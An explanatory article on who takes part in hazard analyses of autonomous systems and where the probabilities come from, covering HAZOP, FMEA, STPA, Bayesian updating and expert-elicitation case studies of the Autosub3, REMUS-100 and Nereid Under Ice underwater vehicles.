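# Combining risk specialists, domain experts and operations data in the hazard analysis of autonomous systems

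## Who analyses the hazards, and what a safety model is built from

Hazard analysis is a structured search for the ways a system can do harm. It covers the sources of danger, what could set them off, and what would follow. Engineers start it before a system enters service and should continue it for as long as the system runs. Work on chemical plants and nuclear reactors shaped many of the methods, which analysts now also apply to autonomous systems. These are machines that sense, decide and move with little or no human control, such as driverless cars, crewless ships, underwater vehicles and some factory robots.

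A hazard analysis of an autonomous system is hard to staff. People trained in risk methods often don't know the particular machine or the industry that will use it, and those who do often have no training in estimating probabilities or searching a design systematically for hazards. Past records would normally help settle disagreements between the two groups, but a new kind of machine has hardly any.

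### Hazard, risk and safety model

Engineers distinguish a hazard, which simply exists, from risk, which includes how likely the hazard is to cause damage. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) popularised the example of the ocean as a hazard. Someone who crosses it in a rowboat runs a great risk, while a passenger on the liner Queen Elizabeth runs a small one because the liner is a safeguard.

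In the older sense, a hazard is an outside source of danger, such as rocks near a ship. Some analysts instead use the word for a state of the system, such as the ship being too close to the rocks to stop. Eclipse, an open-source software foundation, reproduces one such definition in its documentation: a state or set of conditions that leads to a loss when the surroundings are at their worst. This newer sense suits designers, who can't remove the rocks but can keep the ship away from them. Both senses are common, and "hazard" here covers both.

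Kaplan and Garrick defined risk through three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? What are the consequences? Each answer is a triplet of scenario s, probability p and consequence x, and the risk is the whole list:

R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}

They objected to the common shorthand "probability times consequence", because multiplying gives a 1-in-1,000 chance of a hundred deaths the same rating as a 1-in-10 chance of one death, and few people would treat the two alike. *Evolving Perspective of Safety, Reliability, and Security of Autonomous Systems* (Morozov, Grimstad and colleagues, 2025) still starts from the three questions in their definition.

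Nobody can list every scenario. Critics raised this objection to the Reactor Safety Study, a large American analysis of nuclear accidents from 1975. Kaplan and Garrick replied that analysts should add a category called "other" and estimate its probability, using as evidence that nothing in it has happened yet. Garrick later called incompleteness the most prominent criticism of quantitative risk analysis. Whoever has to approve the system can take the probability of "other" as a warning, but a designer can't fix a scenario that nobody has identified. Someone has to think of it first, which is why it matters so much who takes part in the analysis.

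A safety model is a formal description of the hazards, their probabilities and the responses to them, which people use to design, approve or steer the system. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, sketches one for an oil tanker that loses propulsion. It covers whether the crew controls the drift, whether the ship runs aground, whether the tank breaks open and how much oil escapes. It also includes weather, speed, location, engine maintenance and the crew's skill. The model is a Bayesian network, a graph in which each uncertain factor has a table of probabilities given the factors that influence it. Even this small model needs a marine engineer, a seafarer, weather records and someone who can calculate the probabilities.

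### Three methods and the people in the room

HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, came out of the chemical industry. The team divides the design into parts, states the intended behaviour of each part, and then applies a fixed set of guide words to it, such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse", "early" and "late". For each plausible deviation, the team looks for possible causes and consequences. Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, applied the method to an underwater robot that finds its dock by camera. They applied the guide word "no" to the step where camera images reach the image-recognition software. If the camera delivers nothing, the robot takes no action, and the current may push it into an unsafe area. One remedy is a second, acoustic guidance system. They also found that analysing the robot alone misses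 causes in the software's training, such as wrongly labelled images, so they added further rounds of analysis to catch those.

In BSI's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2001), the British printing of the international standard, a HAZOP team has a study leader trained in the method, specialists from several disciplines and, preferably, a recorder. The edition that replaced it, IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), keeps the mixed team under a leader. Qi and colleagues describe the specialists as people with long experience of operations, maintenance and engineering design. Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk Assessment*, add that the leader should be independent, with no responsibility for the process under study.

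Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the component. The team lists how each part, or each step of a procedure, can fail, traces each failure's effect on the whole system, and scores the failures to prioritise them, usually for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. Design engineers who know the parts normally do most of the talking, while a reliability or quality specialist manages the worksheet. When the subject is a work process, the people who carry out the steps should also take part. FMEA works well for examining one critical pump or sensor in depth, but poorly for finding accidents in which every component works.

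Such accidents are the reason for System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) uses the loss of the Mars Polar Lander to explain the method. Sensors on the lander's legs were supposed to detect touchdown so that the software could shut off the descent engines. The legs also produced false signals as they unfolded. Engineers knew of this effect, but the software requirements omitted it. The software treated the false signals as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. The sensors had behaved as expected, and the software had met its requirements.

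*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) sets out four steps for an STPA analysis. The analyst names the losses and hazards to prevent, draws the system as a set of controllers that give commands and receive feedback, looks for unsafe commands, and works out how each could come about. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* lists four ways a command can be unsafe: the controller fails to give a command that safety requires, gives one that does harm, gives one too early or too late, or stops one too soon or holds it too long. For the lander, the unsafe command is "disable thrusters" while the craft is still in the air. An analyst who knows the method usually works with the engineers and operators who know the control loops, because they can say how wrong feedback will affect a controller's model of the system.

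Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the same causal scenarios and more, at lower cost. Because they developed the method, the claim needs support from comparisons made by others. Their theoretical objection to failure probabilities deserves attention whatever those comparisons show. They argue that assigning a probability to a failure assumes that failures occur in some statistically regular way, and that neither software nor people satisfy this assumption. STPA therefore yields no probabilities, which leaves open Kaplan and Garrick's second question, how likely a scenario is. Anyone who has to decide whether a vehicle may sail will still want some answer to that question.

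### What the two kinds of expert know, and what they miss

Risk specialists are trained in methods like these. They search for hazards systematically instead of relying on what comes to mind, and they routinely ask about combinations of failures. Paté-Cornell thinks dependence between failures may be the most important thing that informal risk judgments leave out. For example, two backup systems may look like ample protection even though one flood could disable both.

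The specialist tends to miss whatever the documents leave out. BSI warns that a HAZOP covers only what appears in the design description. Designers mostly describe normal operation and rarely write down what severe vibration, voltage surges or ten years of corrosion will do. Someone who has run a similar machine may know all of these effects without having thought of them as hazards.

Domain experts, such as vehicle engineers, seafarers, machine operators and nurses, know which alarms the crew ignores and which repairs don't last. But Paté-Cornell warns that some experts don't know what they don't know, and some skew their estimates towards the decision they would like. Familiarity can also lead people to take near misses as reassurance. There had been several before the 2010 blowout at BP's well in the Gulf of Mexico, and the crew hoped that a well which had not yet failed catastrophically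 would not do so on their watch. Paté-Cornell advises asking several experts, and only about the parts of a problem where they have real experience. When they disagree, an analyst can weight their answers by credibility or bring them together to compare their information. Expert elicitation is a set procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts and combining them while limiting bias.

Some hazards fall between two fields of expertise. Leveson and Thomas describe a car rental firm in Washington State that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. Ferries move cars with their engines off, so the rental cars would not drive off on arrival, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. Foreseeing this required both the rental firm's knowledge of the device and the ferry crews' knowledge of ferries. A risk specialist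 with only a drawing of the car would probably have missed the hazard too, but might have found it by asking the right people where else the car moves with its engine off.

In a report for the British defence laboratory Dstl, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) list who should take part in the hazard analysis of military autonomous systems that contain machine learning: end users, safety experts, specialists in autonomous systems, and specialists in the particular type of machine learning used. They expect such people to be hard to find, and suggest training staff or enlarging the team.

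A broader group reached much the same view at a workshop in Dublin in August 2022. *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety* (Thieme, Ramos and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 30 participants agreed that computer scientists alone are not enough to assess an autonomous system, and that domain experts "are necessary". They also agreed that risk specialists should join early in the design, which does not always happen, and that regulators could specify which disciplines must be present. The proceedings repeat a remark from an earlier meeting that technical specialists are "by nature optimistic", which makes it harder for them to check their own machines.

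These are the opinions of an invited group in Dublin, most of whom worked at universities and research institutes. The group did not compare the hazard lists of mixed teams with those of computer scientists working alone. Risk researchers would be expected to ask for more risk researchers. Their insistence on domain experts carries more weight, because most of them had no such professional stake in it.

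### Where the numbers can come from

The Dublin participants were equally firm that past accidents and past experience of autonomous systems provide too little data to estimate how often things will go wrong. Old weather records may mislead in a changing climate, and past behaviour doesn't predict future behaviour for cyber security or for software that continues to learn. Yet the participants also complained that analysts often ignore available data. For example, the nuclear industry has long experience of people monitoring remote machinery from control rooms, which is directly relevant to a ship supervised from shore.

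Paté-Cornell sorts the possible sources into five kinds: records from the system itself, records from similar systems elsewhere, tests, engineering models and expert opinion. When engineers first estimated the risks of nuclear power stations, their best experience came from a similar system, the reactors in US Navy submarines. Operations data are records of real use, such as fault logs, incident reports and distance travelled. Controlled-experiment data are measurements from trials or simulations arranged to estimate a particular quantity. An experimenter can produce a rare condition on demand, whereas an operator might wait years for it. But a test is useful only to the extent that it resembles real use, and it covers only the conditions that somebody thought to include.

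### Twenty missions without a loss

Suppose an underwater vehicle has completed 20 missions and come back every time. How safe is it?

Let p be the probability of losing the vehicle on any one mission, the same each time, with missions independent of one another. The chance of 20 safe returns is then (1 − p)²⁰. To find the largest p that fits the record reasonably well, statisticians commonly ask at what value a run this good would happen only 5% of the time:

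(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

After 20 missions without a loss, the 95% upper bound on the probability of loss is about one in seven per mission. A vehicle with a one-in-ten chance of being lost on each mission would still have a 12% chance of surviving all 20. To bring the bound below 1%, the operator would need 299 missions in a row without a loss, and few research vehicles will ever make that many.

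Operations data alone are therefore weak evidence here, and expert judgment alone is no better. Suppose one engineer estimates the loss rate at 1% per mission and another at 5%. Twenty safe missions have a probability of 82% under the first estimate and 36% under the second. That record favours the lower estimate by a factor of a little over two, which is hardly enough to settle the disagreement.

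Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability from evidence, gives a way to use both. Kaplan and Garrick proposed it for power stations. The analyst puts general knowledge and the experience of similar plants into a starting estimate, the prior, and then revises it with the plant's own record. For a loss rate, a convenient prior is a Beta distribution, Beta(a, b), whose mean is a/(a + b). Here a can be read as a number of imagined losses and b as a number of imagined safe returns. After k losses in n missions, the analyst adds k to a and n − k to b, which gives Beta(a + k, b + n − k).

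If the experts estimate a loss rate of 10% and give that estimate the weight of ten missions of evidence, their prior is Beta(1, 9), with mean 1/10. After 20 missions without a loss, the distribution becomes Beta(1, 29), with mean 1/30, or 3.3%, and the 95% upper credible bound on the loss rate falls from 28% to just under 10%. If the vehicle then sinks on its next mission, the distribution becomes Beta(2, 29) and the mean nearly doubles, to 6.5%.

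The answer depends heavily on how much conviction stands behind the 10%. Here is the same opinion at three different weights, after the same 20 safe missions:

| Weight of the prior | Prior | Mean loss rate after 20 safe missions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mission | Beta(0.1, 0.9) | 0.5% |
| 10 missions | Beta(1, 9) | 3.3% |
| 100 missions | Beta(10, 90) | 8.3% |

The highest result is more than seventeen times the lowest, although all three sets of experts said "10%". An analyst who asks only for a best guess therefore has only half of what the calculation needs. Experts find it hard to say how many missions their experience is worth. They also rarely have identical evidence, so their estimates can differ even if Kaplan and Garrick are right that two rational people with identical evidence must arrive at the same risk.

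### What the calculation takes for granted

The biggest assumption is that past and future missions are alike. Twenty summer surveys in calm water are weak evidence about a winter survey in heavy seas, but the formula cannot distinguish between the two conditions. The vehicle may change as well. Morozov and colleagues, reporting on the workshop's 2024 meeting, note that over-the-air software updates can improve a system after release but can also make it less stable. After a large enough update, it's debatable whether the old missions belong to the same vehicle.

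The rate can also drift when nothing appears to have changed. Paté-Cornell recounts that after the Fukushima disaster of 2011, an analyst went back to Japanese earthquake records that begin in the year 840 and found that earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more had become more frequent. When the rate is rising, the long-run average understates the present danger, even with more than a thousand years of data.

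The model also makes smaller assumptions. It treats missions as independent, which is wrong if a worn seal makes every later dive more dangerous. It assumes the experts did not base their 10% estimate on the same 20 missions, because the analyst would then count that evidence twice. The formula also treats a mission from which the vehicle barely returned the same as an uneventful one, so it ignores the near misses that Paté-Cornell and Morozov et al. both want analysts to study.

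The calculation is still useful, but somebody has to decide which missions count as similar, and that takes a person who knows the vehicle and the water as well as a person who knows the formula. That decision can also become outdated. BSI advises a review before any change that could affect safety, and periodic reviews to guard against what it calls "creeping change", the slow build-up of small modifications. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend that qualified people review the hazard list during design and again at fixed points once the system is in use.

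Three questions are worth asking of any hazard analysis: who took part, where the numbers came from, and what made the analysts revise it. The answers vary a good deal across eight cases, which range from a robot submarine under Antarctic ice to language models that draft hazard analyses.

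## An underwater vehicle under Antarctic ice: expert judgments on 63 recorded faults

On 16 February 2005 the National Oceanography Centre in Southampton lost a robot submarine, Autosub2, under the Fimbulisen, an Antarctic ice shelf. Ice shelves are the floating edges of ice sheets, and a vehicle that breaks down under one can't surface. Griffiths and Trembanis place the loss about 15 km in from the seaward edge, beneath 250 m of ice. Nobody could recover the wreck to examine it.

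The board of inquiry had to estimate the cause of the loss, and *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen* (Strutt, 2006) gives its conclusions. The board judged that an abort command and a loss of power were equally likely to have ended the mission. It concluded that the underlying fault was probably introduced during manufacture or assembly (52%) or maintenance (25%), and that a design error was less likely (14%). The board approved of the team's engineering but called its lack of a formal procedure for assessing reliability or technical risk "a major management weakness".

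Gwyn Griffiths of the centre had already assessed the risk in 2003. He went through the vehicle's fault history and decided, on his own, which faults would have led to its loss, treating each as either a certain loss or no loss at all. Brito, Griffiths and Trembranis (2008), in *Eliciting Expert Judgment on the Probability of Loss of an AUV*, acknowledge that critics found this "too insular". (An AUV is an autonomous underwater vehicle.) By then the centre had a successor to the vehicle, Autosub3, and scientists wanted to send it under the ice shelf of Pine Island Glacier in early 2009. Only two AUVs had ever gone under an ice shelf, and their operators had lost both, one on its first such mission and Autosub2 on its second.

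### An owner, a scientist and a team of engineers

Under the centre's new procedure, three parties share the decision. The vehicle's owner, here the centre's director, sets the highest acceptable probability of loss, taking into account what the vehicle cost and what it would cost to replace. The lead scientist lists the missions, with their distances and surroundings. The technical team then calculates the probability of losing the vehicle on those missions. If the result is below the owner's limit, the missions go ahead. If it is above, the scientist and the engineers look for ways to reduce the risk and recalculate, dropping missions if nothing else works.

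This arrangement keeps the people who want the data from deciding how much risk is tolerable. Adrian Jenkins of the British Antarctic Survey, who led the science, asked for four alternative sets of missions. The smallest had three 60 km runs in open water and three of the same length under the outer half of the ice shelf. The director accepted a 10% chance of losing Autosub3 on that set, and up to 23% on the largest.

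### Sixty-three faults and eight outsiders

*Risk Analysis for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations in Extreme Environments* (Brito, Griffiths and Challenor, 2010), the main journal paper on the work, uses the record of 38 Autosub3 missions covering 1,931 km. Ten missions had no faults, and the other 28 had 63 in total. Other accounts by the same group give a figure of ten experts because they include two more people, who answered a differently worded questionnaire. They also give higher fault counts. The total is 67 with four faults from trials in June 2008, and 69 with two more from the Antarctic campaign.

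Brito and Griffiths report in *Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3* that all 63 faults happened in open water. The engineers could therefore learn from the record how often something broke, but not how often such a fault would lead to the loss of the vehicle under ice. They asked eight AUV specialists from other organisations to judge that. None had worked for the centre, and their experience ranged from 18 months to 20 years.

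Each expert read a short description of each fault and gave the probability that it would lead to the loss of the vehicle in open water, in coastal water, under sea ice and under an ice shelf. They rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. The organisers described the four environments in advance, specifying, for example, that the sea ice was up to 2 m thick and that a support ship could break it. They also briefed most of the group on the common biases in probability judgments and reminded them that both earlier vehicles had failed to return from under ice shelves.

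The experts gave 1,863 of the 2,016 possible answers. After a trial with graduate students, the organisers expected the questionnaire to take three to four hours, or less than a minute per judgment, but the experts could take as long as they liked.

Some of the disagreement arose because the experts read the question differently. Before one launch, the crew had found a loose rudder and stern plane and fixed them on deck. Six experts put the risk from this fault under an ice shelf at less than 1%. The other two assumed that nobody had noticed the fault until mid-mission, and gave much higher figures. Brito and colleagues queried about a tenth of the faults and recommended 16 second looks, 15 of them because of misunderstandings like this one. They could see these mistakes only because the experts had attached written reasons to their numbers.

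### Averaging by confidence

To get one number per fault, the team multiplied each expert's probability pᵢ by that expert's confidence rating wᵢ, added up the products and divided by the sum of the ratings:

p = Σ wᵢpᵢ / Σ wᵢ

One fault sent Autosub3 on an uncontrolled heading after engineers had removed a sonar that the navigation relied on. For open water, one expert put the chance of loss at 0.8 with a confidence of 2, which contributes 1.6 to the weighted sum. Another put it at 0.3 with a confidence of 5, which contributes 1.5. The other six experts together contribute 0.228. The confidence ratings add up to 30, so the weighted average is 3.328/30, or 11%. Without the first two experts, it would have been 1%.

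The expert who said 0.8 assumed that the vehicle was 15 km away and that its tracking had also failed. Four of the others assumed that the backup systems were working. So nearly half of the 11% comes from one expert's assumption about the backups. Brito and colleagues recommended that this expert reassess the fault, since Autosub3 did have backup systems.

Confidence ratings are a weak safeguard against this. Brito and colleagues cite evidence that technical expertise doesn't make people's probability estimates less biased, and there is little reason to expect confidence to do better. They also tried a logarithmic pool, which averages the logarithms of the probabilities, and got quite different results. But in a logarithmic pool, a single answer of zero makes the combined probability zero, and five of the eight experts gave at least one zero for open water.

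The team sorted the experts into "optimists", who mostly used low probabilities, and "pessimists", who often used high ones, so that a single average would not hide a real difference of opinion. It sorted them separately for each environment, and several people who were optimists about open water were pessimists about ice. For the ice shelf, Brito and Griffiths count two optimists and six pessimists.

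The line between the groups is debatable. In the 2008 report, one of the two ice-shelf optimists is an expert whose estimates average 7%. The 2009 account lists that expert as a pessimist and instead counts an expert whose estimates average 20% as an optimist. The optimistic estimate for the ice shelf rests on two people, and it isn't obvious that they are the right two.

### From separate faults to a survival curve

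To estimate from the 63 probabilities how likely a vehicle is to return from a 60 km mission, the team adapted the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical statisticians use to estimate survival when some patients leave a study alive.

In the ordinary version, when a vehicle is lost after travelling a distance rᵢ, the missions "at risk" are the nᵢ that got at least that far, and the share of them that survives this point is 1 − 1/nᵢ. The probability of surviving to any distance r is the product of these shares for all the losses before r. Missions that end safely drop out of the count.

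Autosub3 had survived every mission, so the ordinary estimator would have given it a 100% chance of survival at any distance it had covered. The extended version counts a fault as a fraction of a loss. If the experts think that fault eᵢ leads to loss with probability P(eᵢ), then P(eᵢ) replaces the 1:

S(r) = Π (1 − P(eᵢ)/nᵢ), taken over all faults with rᵢ < r

Suppose one fault has a 20% chance of causing a loss and appears when five missions are at risk. The probability of survival falls to 1 − 0.2/5 = 0.96. A second fault has a 50% chance of causing a loss and appears further out, when three missions are at risk. The probability of surviving past both is then 0.96 × (1 − 0.5/3) = 0.80. If both faults had counted as losses, as in the one-person assessment, the probability would have been 0.80 × 0.67 = 0.53.

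The same 50% fault would have lowered the curve by less than 2% if 30 missions had been at risk. The far end of the curve, which matters most for a long run under ice, therefore depends on the few missions that went that far and on the faults that happened to occur on them. Like the calculation with 20 safe missions, the formula assumes that past and future missions are alike, except that the experts have now adjusted for the ice.

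### Back to mitigation

All four sets of missions were well outside the director's limit. The estimates below range from the optimists' figure to the pessimists'. The last column gives the monitored run that the team calculated would bring each set within the limit.

| Set of missions | Director's limit | Estimated probability of loss | Monitored run needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest, no sea ice | 10% | 26–56% | 28 km |
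| Smallest, with sea ice | 17% | 40–81% | 33 km |
| Full, no sea ice | 20% | 53–86% | 43 km |
| Full, with sea ice | 23% | 64–96% | 48 km |

Under the procedure, the team now had to reduce the risk or give up missions, so it made two changes. First, engineers redesigned an actuator that had flooded on mission 402 and left a stern plane stuck, and the analysts then deleted that mission's faults from the data. Second, the team had the vehicle travel some distance in open water, within reach of the ship, before each dive under the ice.

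The monitored run helps because the survival curve is steep at the start. On the optimists' curve for the ice shelf, the probability of survival drops by about 0.10 over the first 30 km and only another 0.02 over the next 70 km. A vehicle that goes straight under the ice for 70 km therefore runs a risk of at least 10%, compared with about 2% for one that covers the same distance under the ice after 30 km of open water without trouble. The steep early drop fits the inquiry's suspicion of assembly and maintenance, since a badly made connector may well fail early.

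Kaplan–Meier curves fall in steps, which makes them awkward for this kind of calculation, so the team fitted a smooth Weibull curve to the same data. Brito, Griffiths and Challenor report that, on this curve, the monitored run cut the optimists' estimate for the smallest set from 0.29 to 0.035. That is a very large reduction for a few hours of extra battery use, but it is based on the judgments of the optimists, who make up a quarter of the panel.

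The 2008 report gives the risk after mitigation as 10, 17, 20 and 23% for the four sets. These figures are exactly the director's limits, so the analysts apparently worked backwards from each limit to the run length that would meet it. That is a reasonable way to plan a mission, but it leaves no margin for errors in the model.

### The collision on mission 431

The ship reached Pine Island Bay in January 2009, when the bay was unusually free of sea ice. After a test run, Autosub3 completed three missions of 60 km each under the ice shelf. On the fourth, mission 431, it was supposed to go 60 km in, but at 55 km its collision avoidance failed and it hit the ice. The vehicle abandoned the mission and navigated back to open water with a damaged nose. It had also found a ridge about 300 m high under the glacier, and Jenkins asked for two more missions to survey it, each with about 100 km under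 the ice.

The crew could replace the broken parts, but someone also had to recalculate the probability of loss. Three of the centre's own experts supplied the judgments for this. The paper lists them by initials, and one is "GG", presumably Griffiths. The judgments therefore came from the same small group that critics had objected to, which may have been unavoidable on a ship in Antarctica. The three put the chance of losing the vehicle in such a collision at 0.58, a strict estimate given that Autosub3 had just survived one.

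The analysts added this fault to the model and fitted a new Weibull curve, with distance in kilometres:

S(r) = exp(−(r/3055)^0.5716)

Brito and Griffiths report that, with a monitored run of 48 km, the risk was about 5% for each of the two missions and 9% for the two combined. The director approved the missions. After a short test run, Autosub3 completed both, and by the end of the campaign it had covered 510 km under the ice shelf.

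The published curve gives those figures only if the 100 km includes the monitored run. Survival is 0.911 at 48 km and 0.868 at 100 km, so the risk is 1 − 0.868/0.911, or 4.7% per mission and 9% over two. But the plan was to travel about 100 km under the ice after the monitored run, for a total of 148 km. Survival at that distance is 0.838, which raises the risk to 8% per mission and 15% over two. The director had earlier accepted 20% for the full set and might well have approved this higher risk too, but the difference is large for a number that was being used to make a decision at sea.

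An exponent below 1 means that the risk per kilometre falls the further the vehicle goes, which is plausible for loose connectors. But a vehicle can't collide with an ice shelf in open water, so a monitored run of 48 km there without trouble is little evidence of whether it will hit one later.

Brito and Griffiths attribute Autosub3's survival to the good reliability it gained from years of improvements. Their colleagues estimated that a vehicle that hits the ice as Autosub3 did is more likely than not to be lost, so the team was probably lucky as well.

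### Operating history against design

Brito, Griffiths and Challenor maintain that a product's reliability comes from its operating history and not from the integrity of its design. The fault log provides good support for this. On one mission a recovery line came loose and wrapped around the propeller. The optimists put the chance of losing the vehicle to this fault under an ice shelf at 0.98. On another mission the network failed, and later tests found badly crimped joints in the wiring. A rudder motor burned out, possibly because the current limit was 3 amps instead of the correct 0.3. An analyst with only the drawings would have struggled to predict any of these faults. The inquiry into Autosub2 had also ranked design well behind assembly and maintenance as a source of failure.

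But the same paper concedes that a fault history can't include faults nobody has seen yet, and that repairs complicate the record. Both limitations weaken the claim more than the paper acknowledges.

The collision was an unseen fault, absent from Autosub3's record because the vehicle had never been under ice. The danger was already known, though. *Autonomous underwater vehicle collision avoidance for under-ice exploration* (Pebody, 2008) describes how a deep ridge of drifting ice off Greenland blocked Autosub2's planned route home in August 2004. A HAZOP team applying the guide word "no" to the collision-avoidance system would very likely have asked what happens if the vehicle doesn't turn in time, which the fault record did not cover. New faults also kept appearing in open water. The four trial missions of June 2008 produced four, and the in-house experts rated one of them at 0.67 under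 an ice shelf.

The analysts deleted the faults of mission 402 because the engineers understood the flooded actuator and had redesigned it. That may have been right, but it relied on a judgment about the integrity of the new design, which had little operating history. The log records a case where a new design failed. Before mission 415, the crew replaced a weak rudder actuator with one of a new design, which overheated and seized on its first outing, and the vehicle spent most of the mission going in circles.

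Operating history is the best evidence about parts that have already had a chance to fail in similar conditions. Assessing repaired parts or operation in new surroundings also requires an analysis of the design.

### Two vehicles with a longer record

*Reliability of Two REMUS-100 AUVs Based on Fault Log Analysis* (Griffiths, Brito and colleagues, 2009) analysed a longer history, which could show whether more data would settle the disagreement between experts. California Polytechnic State University had run two REMUS-100s, which are small commercial AUVs, on 189 missions, mostly in coastal water, without losing either. The log held 507 faults and incidents of 37 kinds. Seven kinds accounted for 92% of the entries, and most of those were trivial, such as a vehicle needing a second attempt to dive.

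Four experts judged each of the 37 kinds of fault once. This time they gave five numbers for each kind instead of one: the lowest and highest plausible probabilities, the median, and the two quartiles. The analysts then applied the judgment to every mission on which that kind of fault had occurred, treating the faults as independent.

Small probabilities of loss added up because the faults were frequent. One expert gave each of the seven common faults a 0.5% chance of causing a loss in coastal water each time it occurred. The diving problem had occurred 133 times, which implies a 49% chance of at least one loss (1 − 0.995¹³³). For all seven faults together, this expert's answers imply a chance of about 90% that the university would have lost a vehicle. People find it hard to tell 0.5% from 0.005% by introspection, and the result here depended on which one the expert chose.

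For a typical coastal mission of 14 km, the optimists' answers gave a 0.3% chance of loss and the pessimists' 1.9%. If all 189 missions had been that long, the probability of no loss would have been about 57% at the optimists' figure and less than 3% at the pessimists'. Griffiths and colleagues therefore judged the pessimists' estimates too high. The experts had made their estimates knowing that the university had lost neither vehicle.

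The operators' skill may be part of the explanation. One expert put the chance of loss at 0.8 for an incident in which a vehicle spent four hours trapped under floating kelp, but gave 50% in a written comment. The crew calculated the vehicle's drift from the wind and current and found it with an acoustic pinger. Griffiths and colleagues note that the crew was prepared for many of the high-risk missions, and a short fault description conveys little of that preparation.

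The monitored run was very effective for Autosub3 but did little for REMUS. A 15 km run before a 25 km mission under sea ice reduced the optimists' estimate only from 4.6% to 3.8%, because the REMUS curve has no steep start. Here the analysts did add the two distances, and read the curve at 40 km. Judging whether a monitored run is worth the battery power requires each vehicle's own record.

The gap between the two groups was wider than it had been for Autosub3. Griffiths and colleagues concluded that averaging the answers of experts who never speak to each other was "of limited value" here, and planned to bring the experts together to agree on a figure. Brito, Griffiths and colleagues (2012) then developed a method based on discussion in *A Behavioral probabilistic risk assessment framework for managing autonomous underwater vehicle deployments*. A later study of a new vehicle compared optimists'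 and pessimists' judgments with what happened at sea.

### Carrying the judgments to other ice

The Autosub3 panel had judged the faults for one kind of sea ice. Sea ice ranges from a thin film to floes several metres thick, and the support ship's power determines whether anyone can reach a stranded vehicle. No panel could judge 63 faults for every combination of ice and ship, so Brito and Griffiths (2016), in *A Bayesian Approach for Predicting Risk of Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Loss*, reuse the panel's judgments with a Bayesian network.

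The user enters the thickness of the ice, the share of the sea it covers and the ship's ice class. One branch of the network estimates how much the ice endangers the vehicle, for example by breaking antennas or damaging the hull. The other estimates how fast the ship could travel to a rescue. The network then moves the experts' original probability for each fault up or down through 16 bands, from below 0.0001 to above 0.9. A ship speed below 3 knots raises the probability, and a speed above 3 knots lowers it. The experts' answers for open water and for the ice shelf set the two extremes, and the revised probabilities go into the same survival formula as before.

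Brito and Griffiths give two examples. For an Autosub2 mission off Greenland in 2004, with mostly scattered ice, the median risk from a fault fell by one band, from 0.03–0.1 to 0.01–0.03. For the Amundsen Sea, with complete ice cover about 2 m thick, the 95th-percentile risk rose by two bands, from 0.03–0.1 to 0.2–0.3. The second example was a prediction for Autosub3's 2009 campaign, based on ice measurements from an earlier voyage, but the 2009 team met no sea ice.

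The experts supplied the starting probabilities, but Brito and Griffiths based the rules for changing them largely on their own assumptions. No record exists of similar faults in different kinds of ice from which to estimate those rules. They checked whether the network behaved plausibly, for example that the danger to the vehicle did not fall as the ice got thicker, but did not compare its output with real losses and recoveries.

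They ran the checks on the ice's effect for two of the 16 bands, and the tables printed with the accepted manuscript contain an oddity in a third band. In the lightest ice conditions, a fault the experts rated at 0.2–0.3 usually drops to 0.01–0.03, while a less dangerous fault, rated at 0.1–0.2, never drops below 0.03. The more dangerous fault therefore comes out as the safer one. This may be just a typing error, but checking all 16 bands would have caught it.

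## A new vehicle with no history: expert estimates checked against 16 missions

In June 2012 the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution (WHOI), in Massachusetts, was preparing a new robot for work under polar ice. The robot had been designed but had not yet run any missions, so there was no fault log to judge. WHOI's *Nereid Under Ice* (2022) describes the vehicle as a hybrid that can navigate on its own or be steered by pilots on a ship through an optical fibre about as thin as a human hair. The fibre also carries live video, so scientists can change the route when they see something interesting.

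### Five experts and 113 ways to fail

*On the Reliability of Experts' Assessments for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Risk* (Brito and Chang, 2018) describes how analysts estimated the risk from the design alone. They divided a deployment into 18 states, from preparation on deck to travel with or without the tether, and drew 30 fault trees for the moves between states. The published results cover one tree, for a vehicle travelling under ice. This tree has 113 failure modes, such as a thruster fault or a flooded housing.

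Five experts met at WHOI to assign probabilities to the failure modes. They came from oceanographic centres in the United States, France and Britain, and each had more than ten years of experience. The Autosub3 panel had consisted of outsiders, but this one probably included people close to the vehicle. The initials MJ and DY match Jakuba and Yoerger, two of the engineers who wrote the paper introducing its design. For every failure mode, each expert gave a lowest plausible, a median and a highest plausible probability for a 20-hour mission, making 1,695 estimates in all.

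As with Autosub3, the analysts then split the answers into an optimistic group and a pessimistic group and averaged each, this time without confidence ratings. But they formed new groups for each failure, so MJ counts as a pessimist about the thrusters and an optimist about the depth sensor, where the pessimistic group has only one member.

This regrouping exaggerates the disagreement. Suppose one expert gives two parts failure probabilities of 1% and 10%, and another gives 10% and 1%. Both think there is an 11% chance that at least one part fails. If an analyst puts the low answers in one model and the high answers in another, the optimistic model gives 2% and the pessimistic model gives 19%, and neither expert believes either figure.

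### How a fault tree adds up the estimates

A fault tree starts from the accident, here the failure of the transit, and branches down to the individual faults that could cause it. Two kinds of gate connect the levels. Under an OR gate, any one of the faults below is enough. If the faults are independent, the probability that at least one happens is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

An AND gate requires all the faults to happen together, as when a main system and its backup both fail, and the probability is the product p₁p₂…pₙ. For two faults with a 10% chance each, an OR gate gives 19% and an AND gate gives 1%.

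An OR gate can make a long list of faults look dangerous even when each fault is unlikely. If each of 113 independent faults had only a 0.5% chance of ending the mission, the total would be 43%. Small errors in the estimates add up in the same way, including those from any habit of rounding negligible risks up to a number that seems reasonable.

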